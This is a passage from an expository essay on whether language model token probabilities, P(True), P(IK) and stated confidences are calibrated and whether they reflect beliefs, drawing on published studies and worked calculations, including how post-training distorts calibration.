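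In their example, whenever a model's semantic confidence is 70%, its answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could improve by giving less probability to every wording of its top answer in these cases. Multiplying the probability of each of those wordings by 0.643, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the top answer's total from 0.70 to 0.60 and reduces the expected loss by about 0.023 per question.

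The same calculation works for any level of confidence. Let c be the probability of the top answer, counting all its wordings, and let a be how often the answer in the text has that meaning. If the model multiplies the probability of those wordings by eᵗ and rescales, its expected loss changes by

L(t) = log(1 − c + c eᵗ) − a t

At t = 0, where the model's confidence is unchanged, the slope of this curve is c − a. If c is larger than a, making t slightly negative lowers the loss by reducing the model's confidence, and if c is smaller, making t slightly positive lowers it by raising the confidence. No such adjustment helps if c = a. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its loss on them.

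This equivalence is a theorem, but it does not show that real models have reached the point where no adjustment helps. To argue that they have, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training has already found any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The assumption is fairly weak, since it allows a model to be far from the best possible predictor, and there are proofs of related results for simpler cases. It also fits the way developers usually train language models, stopping before the loss on new text starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often continue past that point because they care more about accuracy, and many of those classifiers are overconfident.

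The adjustment also has to be easy for a program that writes one token at a time. Suppose a model needs to lower the total probability of "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". It has to start with the first token, when "It" and "The" could still lead to Sydney. To make the right change, it must be able to predict how likely its answer is to name each city, which doesn't require identifying the correct city.

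On this explanation, a base model should therefore be calibrated if it can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on school maths problems by training a small add-on to make that prediction for five base models. Calibration was better where the add-on's predictions were more accurate. A model can usually predict the spread for questions such as what the capital of France is. It often can't when it has to work through a long problem first, which is why step-by-step reasoning can spoil calibration.

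The argument applies only to the most probable answer. Calibrating the probabilities of every possible answer would require far more adjustments than a model could easily learn. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.69 and "Sydney" 0.25, the argument supports treating the 0.69 as a rate of success over many similar questions, but not the 0.25.

### Why calibrated models still make mistakes

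Kalai and Vempala proved that a well-calibrated model must make up some kinds of fact at a certain rate.

They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. A standard statistical estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is that about 20% of new statements from the same source will give birthdays that the training text does not contain. A model that matches the source must therefore put about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has never seen. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and for each person 364 dates are wrong and only one is right. Almost all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements. In outline, the result is

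error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by a wider margin. The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that appear many times, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent the titles of well-known books.

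Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to answers to questions, including "I don't know". They also relate how often a model makes errors to how well it recognises them. In their hypothetical test, half the statements are true ones from the training text, half are random falsehoods, and the model's probabilities are used to tell them apart. The model generates false statements at a rate at least about twice its error rate on this test. A model can only guess at birthdays it has never seen, so it misjudges half the statements about them, and nearly every birthday it writes is wrong.

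Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make them, but it would not be calibrated as a predictor of text. The formula also does not precisely predict how often a particular model will be wrong. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration (2025)* reports that the strength of the relationship varies considerably with model type, model size and the data.

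Both readings can explain why a model invents a birthday. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, its credence in each date should be about 1/365. If it is predicting the words of a writer who knows the birthday, it should also give each date about 1/365, because it cannot tell which date the writer will put. The readings differ over how probable "I don't know" should be. Someone with a credence of 1/365 in every date would normally admit to not knowing. A text predictor gives "I don't know" only the probability that the writer would say it, which is low because people who start a sentence about a birthday usually know the date. Base models tend to supply a date, which suggests that they choose words as a writer would, although the relative probabilities of the dates could still match a degree of belief.

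### Does calibration show that the model has beliefs?

When someone says they are 70% sure of each of many answers and is right about 70% of the time, their degrees of belief are well calibrated. The same record in a base model doesn't by itself show that the model has degrees of belief, because its probabilities can be compared with more than one thing.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes kinds of calibration by their targets. A model's confidence in a claim should match how often claims made with that confidence are correct, while the range of opinions a model represents should match the actual range.

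Training compares a base model with text. In the calculation above, a is how often the text gives the model's top answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Kalai and Vempala likewise define calibration by how often statements occur in natural language. *Innovation (2026)* points out that their framework has no separate idea of truth. In it, a fact is anything the source of the training text could contain, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, an error is any statement Wikipedia does not make.

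Researchers nevertheless test calibration against answer keys, and for most quiz questions the true answer is also the one the quiz writer would give, because people who write quizzes generally look up the answers. If they always give the true answer, then by the formula for combining the writer and the fact, a model that reports its credence and a model that predicts the quiz writer will give the same number for every question. Either both are calibrated or neither is, and adding more quiz questions won't distinguish them. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not differentiate between "the truth" and "what humans say".

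Good calibration does rule out the possibility that a model is confident in its answers but expects many writers to get them wrong. Suppose a model had a credence of 0.98 in each of its answers but expected 30% of writers to give a common wrong answer. It would give its top answers a probability of about 0.69 and be right 98% of the time, so it would look severely underconfident. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested did not show this pattern when answering directly. They apparently made little allowance for careless writers, which makes sense because each prompt began with five worked examples in the style of a quiz.

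### What an average can hide

A good overall result can also conceal a group of questions on which the probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a probability of 0.7, and 720 of them are right. The gap is 0.02, which is within the range of chance. But 30 of the questions concern popular misconceptions, and the model gets all of those wrong:

| Questions | Number | Right | Share right | Gap from 0.70 |
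|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 72% | 0.02 |
| Popular misconceptions | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| Others | 970 | 720 | 74% | 0.04 |

A calibrated model would get about 21 of the 30 misconception questions right, and the chance of it getting none right is practically zero. The overall error is only 0.02, partly because the model's slight underconfidence on the other questions offsets this failure. Calculating the error separately for the two groups raises it to 0.06. The failure would be hard to notice in the overall figure even without the underconfidence. If the model got exactly 70% of the other 970 questions right, the total would be 679, or 67.9%, and the overall gap would be only 0.021.

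*Beyond calibration (2022)* explains that a calibrated score of 0.7 is an average over all the cases that receive it. Half of those cases might have a chance of 0.5 and half a chance of 0.9, so the score would be wrong for every one of them. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective (2024)* applies this to language models and finds that standard corrections fix the average but leave large errors in some subgroups. In one case, a standard correction improved the overall score, but the paper's measure of differences within groups rose from 0.95 to 1.14. Correcting each subgroup separately reduced that measure to zero.

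The 30 misconceptions don't prove the writer-prediction reading, since the model might have learned them as beliefs. The writer-prediction reading also doesn't always predict such a failure. If a model could recognise questions with a popular wrong answer, and the quiz writers in its training text answered them correctly, the model could lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities on just those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues use a similar argument to explain how one model can be calibrated on several datasets at once if it can tell them apart.

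The results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, fit this account. Kadavath and colleagues found that when the options appeared in the prompt, large models were well calibrated on it and larger models no longer gave worse answers. A lettered list suggests an exam, and whoever writes an exam usually knows that the misconception is false. Nakkiran and colleagues, who used open questions, did not test TruthfulQA but wrote that they would expect models to behave differently on it. Their theory assumes that the test resembles the training text, but people's usual answers to these questions differ from the answer key.

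### Questions that could separate the readings

To separate the readings, a calibration test needs questions for which the writer's likely answer differs from the truth. The table shows what each reading predicts, assuming that the model has accurate information about the facts:

| Questions | Credence reading | Writer-prediction reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trivia with a correct key | Probabilities match the key | Probabilities match the key |
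| Trivia with a mistaken key | The true answer gets the higher probability | The key's answer gets the higher probability |
| Misconceptions in both an exam and a forum post | The same probabilities in both | More probability on the misconception in the forum post |
| Obvious facts that people seldom mention | Yellow for a typical banana | Green more often than bananas are green |

Answer keys with mistakes would make an especially direct test, because the text would still look like a careful quiz. A trivia book might state, for example, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The mistake has to be predictable, since neither reading implies that the model should predict a random misprint. The researcher would also have to check that the book was not in the training text, because the model could otherwise repeat its answers from memory.

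Another approach is to control the training text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training (2026)* describes small models trained on problems that each appear twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would prefer the correct answer 50% of the time. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer 59.0% of the time, while models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance.

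This is evidence that the 86-million-parameter model did more than match the frequency of each answer. But the likely reason is that correct answers follow a rule, which makes them easier to learn than random errors. The paper suggests that a false but consistent system of answers would not have the same disadvantage. If so, training favours truth only where the truth is more regular than the alternatives. That would give little protection against a misconception that many people repeat in the same form.

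### The best case for the credence reading

Calibration still provides some support for the credence reading. The small and large models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested differed greatly in accuracy on the same questions, and each model's confidence roughly matched its own accuracy. If the probability on an answer were just the share of writers who give it, it would be the same for every model, because that share depends only on the text. The probabilities therefore contain information about what each model has and hasn't learned.

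In a well-made quiz, a model's uncertainty about the writer's answer is hard to separate from its uncertainty about the facts. The quiz writer knows the answer, so disagreement between writers contributes almost nothing to the probability. If a model gives "Canberra" 0.69 as the capital of Australia, and grouping and format have not distorted the number, the remaining 0.31 comes from the model's own lack of information. Supporters of the writer-prediction reading can call this uncertainty about what the quiz writer will put, but a model that expects the writer to be right can be unsure of that only to the extent that it is unsure of the capital.

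Nakkiran and colleagues' condition adds to the case for reading token probabilities as degrees of belief. It requires a calibrated model to have information about the spread of its answers before it starts to write, and we would expect someone with a degree of belief to have something similar. The comparison is limited because the condition concerns which answers the model will give, not which are true.

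One could also accept the calibration results without saying anything about belief. On this view, researchers are only extracting probabilities with a useful property, whether or not they reflect credences. Keeling and Street reject this as an account of what researchers mean, because those who develop the measurements say they want to find out how confident a model is. But the researchers' claims could be sincere and still false. A forecaster who needs reliable probabilities for trivia answers can use the numbers either way.

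The strongest conclusion that calibration supports therefore applies only to a particular kind of text. When a base model answers directly in the style of a reliable quiz, its semantic confidence behaves like a well-calibrated credence about what the answer key contains. That confidence is also a credence about Australia only to the extent that the model treats the key as a guide to the truth.

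## Asking the model to judge its own answer

Instead of inferring a model's confidence from the probability of an answer, a researcher can ask the model whether the answer is right. Researchers do this in three main ways, shown here for the question of what Australia's capital is:

| Measure | What the prompt contains | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | The question, a proposed answer such as "Sydney", and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" | The probability of "(A)" |
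| P(IK), the "probability that I know" | The question alone | The output of an extra component, trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly |
| Verbal confidence | The question, with a request for a best guess and the probability that it is correct | The number the model writes, such as "70%" |

P(True) is a token probability, like the 0.69 on "Canberra", but the token is a judgment of an answer. Verbal confidence is part of the text the model writes. P(IK) comes from a separate output that isn't used to choose words.

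### Judging a proposed answer

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on answers written by their own base models. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, supplying the last word of a passage, school maths problems and short computer programs. For each question, they sampled an answer at temperature 1, put it into a new prompt as the proposed answer, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "True".

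The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. This advantage grew with model size, although larger models also wrote more convincing answers. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them.

The cut-off of 0.5 worked well only when the prompt contained suitable examples. With a fixed set of six examples from mixed tasks, nearly all arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, right or wrong, so the cut-off removed very few of them. The right answers still tended to score higher. Using twenty examples from the same task mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

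A model's own answers were also harder to judge than multiple-choice options. This makes sense, because a model tends to write answers it already rates as plausible. For models of every size, answers from smaller models were easier to judge. A language model usually cannot tell whether it wrote the proposed answer, so P(True) is a judgement of an answer and not specifically of the model's own work.

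The model judged its answers better when the prompt also showed it other answers it had sampled. In one example, which asks who was the third president of the United States, the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas": Thomas Jefferson twice, and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. It then proposes Monroe as the answer to judge. The list shows the model the alternatives and how often it produces each one. P(True) improved considerably on tasks with short answers, and less on maths problems and programs, where two correct solutions can look quite different.

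### When the answer and the verdict disagree

The probability of an answer reflects what comes next in a text, while P(True) reflects whether a given answer is correct. The two can therefore differ widely for the same city. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.97 that Australia's capital is Canberra and 0.03 that it is Sydney. It expects 28% of writers to put "Sydney" whatever the capital is, and the rest to name the true capital. After "The capital of Australia is", it gives "Sydney" a probability of

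0.28 + 0.72 × 0.03 = 0.30

Now the researcher proposes "Sydney" and asks the model whether that answer is true or false. The number of people who write "Sydney" no longer matters. If the model expects the verdict to be correct, it gives "True" a probability of 0.03.

If a model had a credence of 0.30 that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and predicted that every writer would know the capital, it would assign 0.30 both to "Sydney" as the answer and to the verdict that this answer is correct. A large drop in probability from the answer to the verdict therefore suggests that the model predicts mistakes in writers' answers that it does not predict in the verdict.

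Such disagreements are common. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) took ten candidate answers from Qwen3-8B, a small post-trained model, for each of 1,000 trivia questions. The answer the model was most likely to write also had the highest P(True) for only 592 of the questions.

P(True) is not always the better guide. In the same tests, many answers had scores close to 1, and any cut-off that kept a useful share of the right answers also let through at least 24% of the wrong ones. Wang and Stengel-Eskin think that a model with little information about a topic tends to accept whatever the prompt proposes. In their example, a model with no information about someone called Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They note that this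 is not necessarily irrational, since somebody proposing a date is some evidence for it.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's correction is to score several rival answers and divide each score by the total if the total exceeds 1. If "Canberra" gets 0.90, "Sydney" 0.40 and "Melbourne" 0.20, the total is 1.50 and the corrected scores are 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. They then average the corrected score with the share of sampled answers that agree. The combined method lowered calibration error by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on the harder SimpleQA, compared with the best alternative. The correction assumes that the model has underlying confidences that sum to 1, and that the prompt inflates them all by the same factor. The correction's success makes it useful for forecasting, but is only weak evidence that the model has such confidences.

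### Predicting what a marker would write

"True" is also a token that somebody might write. The P(True) prompt looks like part of a marked quiz, and a model trained to predict text should continue it with the verdict the marker is likely to give. The formula for combining the writer and the fact then applies to the marker. If 20% of markers accept "Sydney" whatever the capital is, the model with a credence of 0.03 in Sydney gives "True" a probability of

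0.20 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.22

The earlier figure of 0.03 depended on a reliable marker. Kadavath and colleagues describe P(True) as asking whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". Their worked examples also contained correct verdicts, which would lead a text predictor to predict a reliable marker's verdicts. A direct test would replace these examples' verdicts with those of someone who believes popular myths. If P(True) for a myth then rose, P(True) would be at least partly a prediction of what the marker would say.

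The same objection applies to confidence that a model states in words. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, warn that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual", without sharing that person's beliefs. They designed an experiment in which imitation would fail. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 × 7, so copying human confidence would make it far too sure of its arithmetic.

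Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction. Each came with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence level equal to the model's measured accuracy on that type of question. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The stated confidence remained moderately calibrated, but it was too low on the questions with several right answers, which were easier for GPT-3 than the training questions.

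In one version, the confidence levels were the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". The names worked very slightly better than words from "lowest" to "highest". People don't use "john" to express a level of confidence, so GPT-3 must have learned the scale from the training examples and not from how people use the words.

GPT-3 may still have learned only which types of question tend to be hard. Lin and colleagues compared it with a simple formula that used the number of digits, the type of sum and the way the numbers were written. On questions with several right answers, the formula's Brier score was 0.297, barely worse than GPT-3's 0.290. The gap was larger on multiplication and division, where the formula scored 0.177 and GPT-3 scored 0.127, so GPT-3 had some information that the formula lacked. The training labels also encouraged GPT-3 to judge questions by type. A correct answer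 to 10 × 10 could get a low label because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

### Training a model to predict its own success

P(IK) is a stronger reply to the imitation objection. No human-written text records which trivia questions a new language model will get right, so the model cannot learn this by copying people.

Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and marked them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the model for P(IK), the probability of "I know", and trained the whole network with log loss to predict the label from the question. For a question with 20 right answers, the loss is lowest when P(IK) is 20/30, or 0.67. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but they saw no major benefit in early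 results.

After training on TriviaQA, P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions. The results on other tasks were mixed:

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
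| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The four training tasks were the first four in the table, so the school maths problems were new in both cases. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well but was badly calibrated on them. On the missing-word task, P(IK) was too low for nearly every passage, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 0.5. Wider training turned underconfidence on the school maths problems into overconfidence.

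P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant information, although training had used only bare questions. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it went from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

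Hints for maths problems had a similar effect. P(IK) generally rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. It rose less when the hints led to a wrong answer, and it fell when they came from a different problem. Although misleading hints still raised P(IK) somewhat, the pattern suggests that it depends on whether the model can find the answer, and not only on how obscure the question looks.

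### Is a predictor of success a belief?

P(IK) could still measure how hard a question is for models in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size, A and B, that had learned from different collections of text. Only A answered 650 of the trivia questions correctly, and only B answered another 826 correctly. A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averaged 0.477 on its own set and 0.409 on A's. Each model's P(IK) therefore contained some information specific to that model, but the differences were only about 6 percentage points.

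In a second test, they trained each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. Model B predicted A's successes as well as A did, both with an AUROC of 0.863, but A predicted B's successes less well than B did (0.846 against 0.872). If P(IK) gave a model special access to its own beliefs, we would expect each model to be consistently better at predicting its own successes. Such an advantage would be hard to detect here, though, because the two models answered many of the same questions correctly, and each could use its own knowledge as a guide to the other's.

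Another reason not to treat P(IK) as a credence is that it is trained to predict the share of sampled answers that are right, which depends on how the model writes as well as on what it has learned. The model with a credence of 0.97 in Canberra writes "Canberra" only 70% of the time when it is predicting a mixed group of writers, so a perfect P(IK) for that prompt would be 0.70. If the researcher lowered the temperature so that the model always wrote "Canberra", the correct P(IK) would be 1, although the model's credence would still be 0.97.

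Kadavath and colleagues mention an example from Owain Evans in which a model can succeed without any knowledge. If asked to name a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100, a model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time.

P(IK) can also be low when the model gives its answer a high probability. Suppose a model always writes "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, but has learned in training that it usually fails on questions about capitals that are not the largest city. It would give "Sydney" a probability of 1 and have a P(IK) near 0. A teacher who has marked a pupil's work for years can predict the pupil's mistakes without sharing the pupil's beliefs, and the extra output may predict the model's mistakes in the same way. I think P(IK) therefore answers the objection that the model is only imitating writers, but does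 not establish that it has beliefs. To count as a credence, the estimate would at least have to affect what the model writes next, for instance by making it choose another city.

### Asking for an explicit probability

Wagner and Abend propose that users who want the probability of an event ask the model to write it down. They call this second-order prediction, because the model predicts a probability instead of an outcome.

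A writer who must guess how the weighted coin will land and wants to be right should always name the more likely side. If asked how likely heads is, the same writer should state the probability.

The argument also applies to facts. Suppose two models give the same date for an economist's birthday, but one adds that it isn't sure. If the date is each model's best guess, both should give it a probability near 1, and only the added words would show that their confidence differs.

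Asking for a probability works only if the writer's idea of accuracy rewards honest ones. Suppose the writer reports q for a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, and the penalty is the distance between q and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. The expected penalty is

0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q

This is lowest at q = 1, so the writer should exaggerate. If the penalty is the squared distance, as in the Brier score, the expected penalty is

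0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q²

This is lowest at q = 0.6. Wagner and Abend's writer has to be trying either to report the probability itself or to do well on a score of the second kind.

The proposal also doesn't settle whose probability the model writes. If a forum user is certain that the capital is Sydney, the best prediction of the probability that user would report is "100%". Wagner and Abend recognise that the reported probability will match the event's probability only if the writer's belief is unbiased. They also accept that current models may report probabilities badly, and that listing the probabilities of many long outputs is impractical. But they regard these as limits of a model's knowledge or reasoning, which ordinary post-training can improve. Developers would have to change the training text or the loss to make token probabilities match the probabilities of events.

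### How accurate are stated probabilities?

Early results were encouraging for factual questions. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five post-trained models, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT. These are the calibration errors for ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, on trivia, science questions and popular misconceptions:

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
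| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated probability with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated probabilities with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Stated probabilities generally had the lowest errors, especially when the prompt asked for four guesses and a probability for each. Psychologists have found that people also become less overconfident after considering alternatives. But on the science questions, an early version of Claude had a higher error with a stated probability and one guess (0.265) than with sampled answers (0.216).

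Tian and colleagues also let the models choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". They first converted the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people. On TruthfulQA, ChatGPT's error was 0.306 with these numbers, but fell to 0.125 when the researchers replaced them with how often ChatGPT had been right after using each phrase. Its choice of phrase was therefore informative, but it did not use phrases such as "likely" the way people usually do.

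Results were less favourable in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which tested five models on maths, law, ethics and other subjects. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 did best, but its average calibration error was 0.18 and its AUROC was 0.627, not much better than guessing which answers were right. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school maths problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was therefore only 0.064, even though its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

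The two studies are compatible, because Tian and colleagues mainly compared stated probabilities with token-based measures that were even worse, and two of their three tests covered simple factual recall. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence, since similar round numbers are common in training text. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Zhou and colleagues found that expressions of high certainty in a prompt made models less accurate. Adding a confident phrase to the prompt should not have this effect if the phrase only reports what the model knows.

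More recent models do better but are still overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on difficult tests, such as logic problems from a law school entrance exam, and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern. One explanation is that stated confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy, so it changes too little as questions get harder.

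Michael and colleagues also tested models on probabilities that can be calculated from US life tables. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Models trained to reason at length stated 53.5% on average, and the true figure was 54.2%. Ordinary chat models stated 66.5% on average, and the true figure was 52.8%. For the one-year range, the average stated probability across all models was 34.2%, and the true figure was 9.6%. The reasoning models' results support Wagner and Abend's view that better reasoning can improve stated probabilities, at least for events whose chance a model can calculate.

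Small models are much worse at judging their own answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. These models evidently contain information about their likely mistakes that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

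Checking whether a model's words match its internal confidence requires a measure of that confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used three measures, based on token probabilities, the network's internal state and agreement between samples. They compared each with how decisive the wording was at every step of a model's reasoning. The match was poor, and training models to reason did not by itself improve it. The measures also disagreed with one another, averaging 0.91, 0.76 and 0.73 for one small DeepSeek model on competition maths. A model's words can therefore match its confidence by one measure but not by another, so a mismatch is not enough to show that the model has misreported a belief.

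### Rewarding accurate reports

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state a confidence q, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

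p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average score is highest when q = p, where it equals p². For an answer of "Canberra" with a 0.69 chance of being right, stating 69% earns 0.48 on average and stating 100% earns 0.38. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and honestly stating 0% earns 0.

Log loss would not work as the penalty here, although it also rewards honest probabilities. If the model gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right and reported that confidence, it would score 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it cannot exceed 1.

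Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary reward training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other question sets, the error was 0.46 after ordinary training, 0.40 for the base model and 0.21 with the new reward. An error of 0.21 is still large, so the good calibration on the training task only partly carried over to other questions.

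The answers' token probabilities still contained useful information. On the training task, their average had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 for the trained reports, but its calibration error was 0.36. The model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, before writing it out, which pushed the probabilities up.

*ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the tokens that express confidence. It proves that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to the true chance that its answer is right. If that chance is 0.69 and the available tokens go up in steps of ten percentage points, the ideal model gives the token "70%" a probability of 1, so its doubt about the answer appears only in the text and not in the token probability. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends Brier-based rewards to the confidence a model expresses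 while reasoning.

These rewards weaken the imitation objection because they depend on whether the model's reports match its own results, not on whether it writes what a person would write. They don't resolve the other difficulty with P(IK), that a report can predict success without being a belief. Damani and colleagues also trained a second network to judge the answers of the ordinary reward-trained model. On the training task it did almost as well as the trained reports, with a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, although it was judging another model's work. On new tasks its AUROC fell to 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the model that reported on its own answers. One explanation they suggest is that a single model can use the same internal information to solve a problem and to judge the solution. If so, the reports draw on something closer to the model's own view of the answer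 than an outside judge can access.

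## Reading the number after post-training

Most people use post-trained models, and post-training changes what the probability of an answer is optimized for. A base model and its post-trained version could contain the same information about Australia and still give "Canberra" very different probabilities.

### What each kind of training aims for

The first stage is usually imitation. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, again using log loss. The target is therefore how often each answer appears in this collection. Wagner and Abend point out that these frequencies can differ from those in ordinary text, because the collection contains only helpful responses. If the people who wrote the answers always looked up the facts, a model with a credence of 0.69 that Canberra is the capital should give "Canberra" a probability of 0.69, as it would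 in a well-made quiz.

The next stage usually involves rewards. The model writes an answer, and a human rater, a network trained on raters' judgments, or an automatic check scores it. The score depends only on that answer, not on the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives.

Suppose that developers reward a model for naming the right capitals of many countries other than Australia. Each question has two plausible answers, the model's preferred one is right 69% of the time, and the model cannot tell which ones it has wrong. If it gives its preferred answer with probability q, its average reward is

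0.69q + 0.31(1 − q) = 0.31 + 0.38q

The average is 0.57 when q is 0.69 and rises to 0.69 when q is 1, so always giving the preferred answer is the best policy. A model that follows this policy will give "Canberra" a probability close to 1, although it has learned nothing new about Australia.

In practice, developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With this penalty, the best q satisfies

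q / (1 − q) = (0.69 / 0.31) × exp(0.38 / β)

The probability rises from 0.69 to 0.76 if β is 1, to 0.87 if β is ⅓, and to 0.99 if β is 0.1. The final number therefore depends partly on β, a setting that has nothing to do with capitals.

Another common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one to the other. It uses a log loss, but to score a prediction of which answer the rater will prefer, and β again limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Suppose 69% of raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", and the model initially gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss is lowest when that probability is above 0.999. If every rater prefers "Canberra", the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log probabilities grows, however large it gets.

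### Calibration before and after

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the probabilities the base version of GPT-4 gave to the lettered options closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, the match was much worse. OpenAI also found that the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, so the model had probably not lost much knowledge.

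In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar change in models they had trained with human ratings to be helpful and harmless. The probabilities looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Changing the temperature never changes which answer is most probable, so the training seemed to have exaggerated the gaps between the answers' probabilities without changing their order.

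The formula for the penalty suggests why a single temperature could roughly undo the effect of reward training on probabilities. With β at ⅓, reward training moves a probability of 0.69 to 0.87 and one of 0.90 to 0.99. A temperature of 2.5 then brings them back to 0.68 and 0.86. This is a simplified case with two answers and a reward for being right. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reward training might distort probabilities in ways that a temperature cannot correct.

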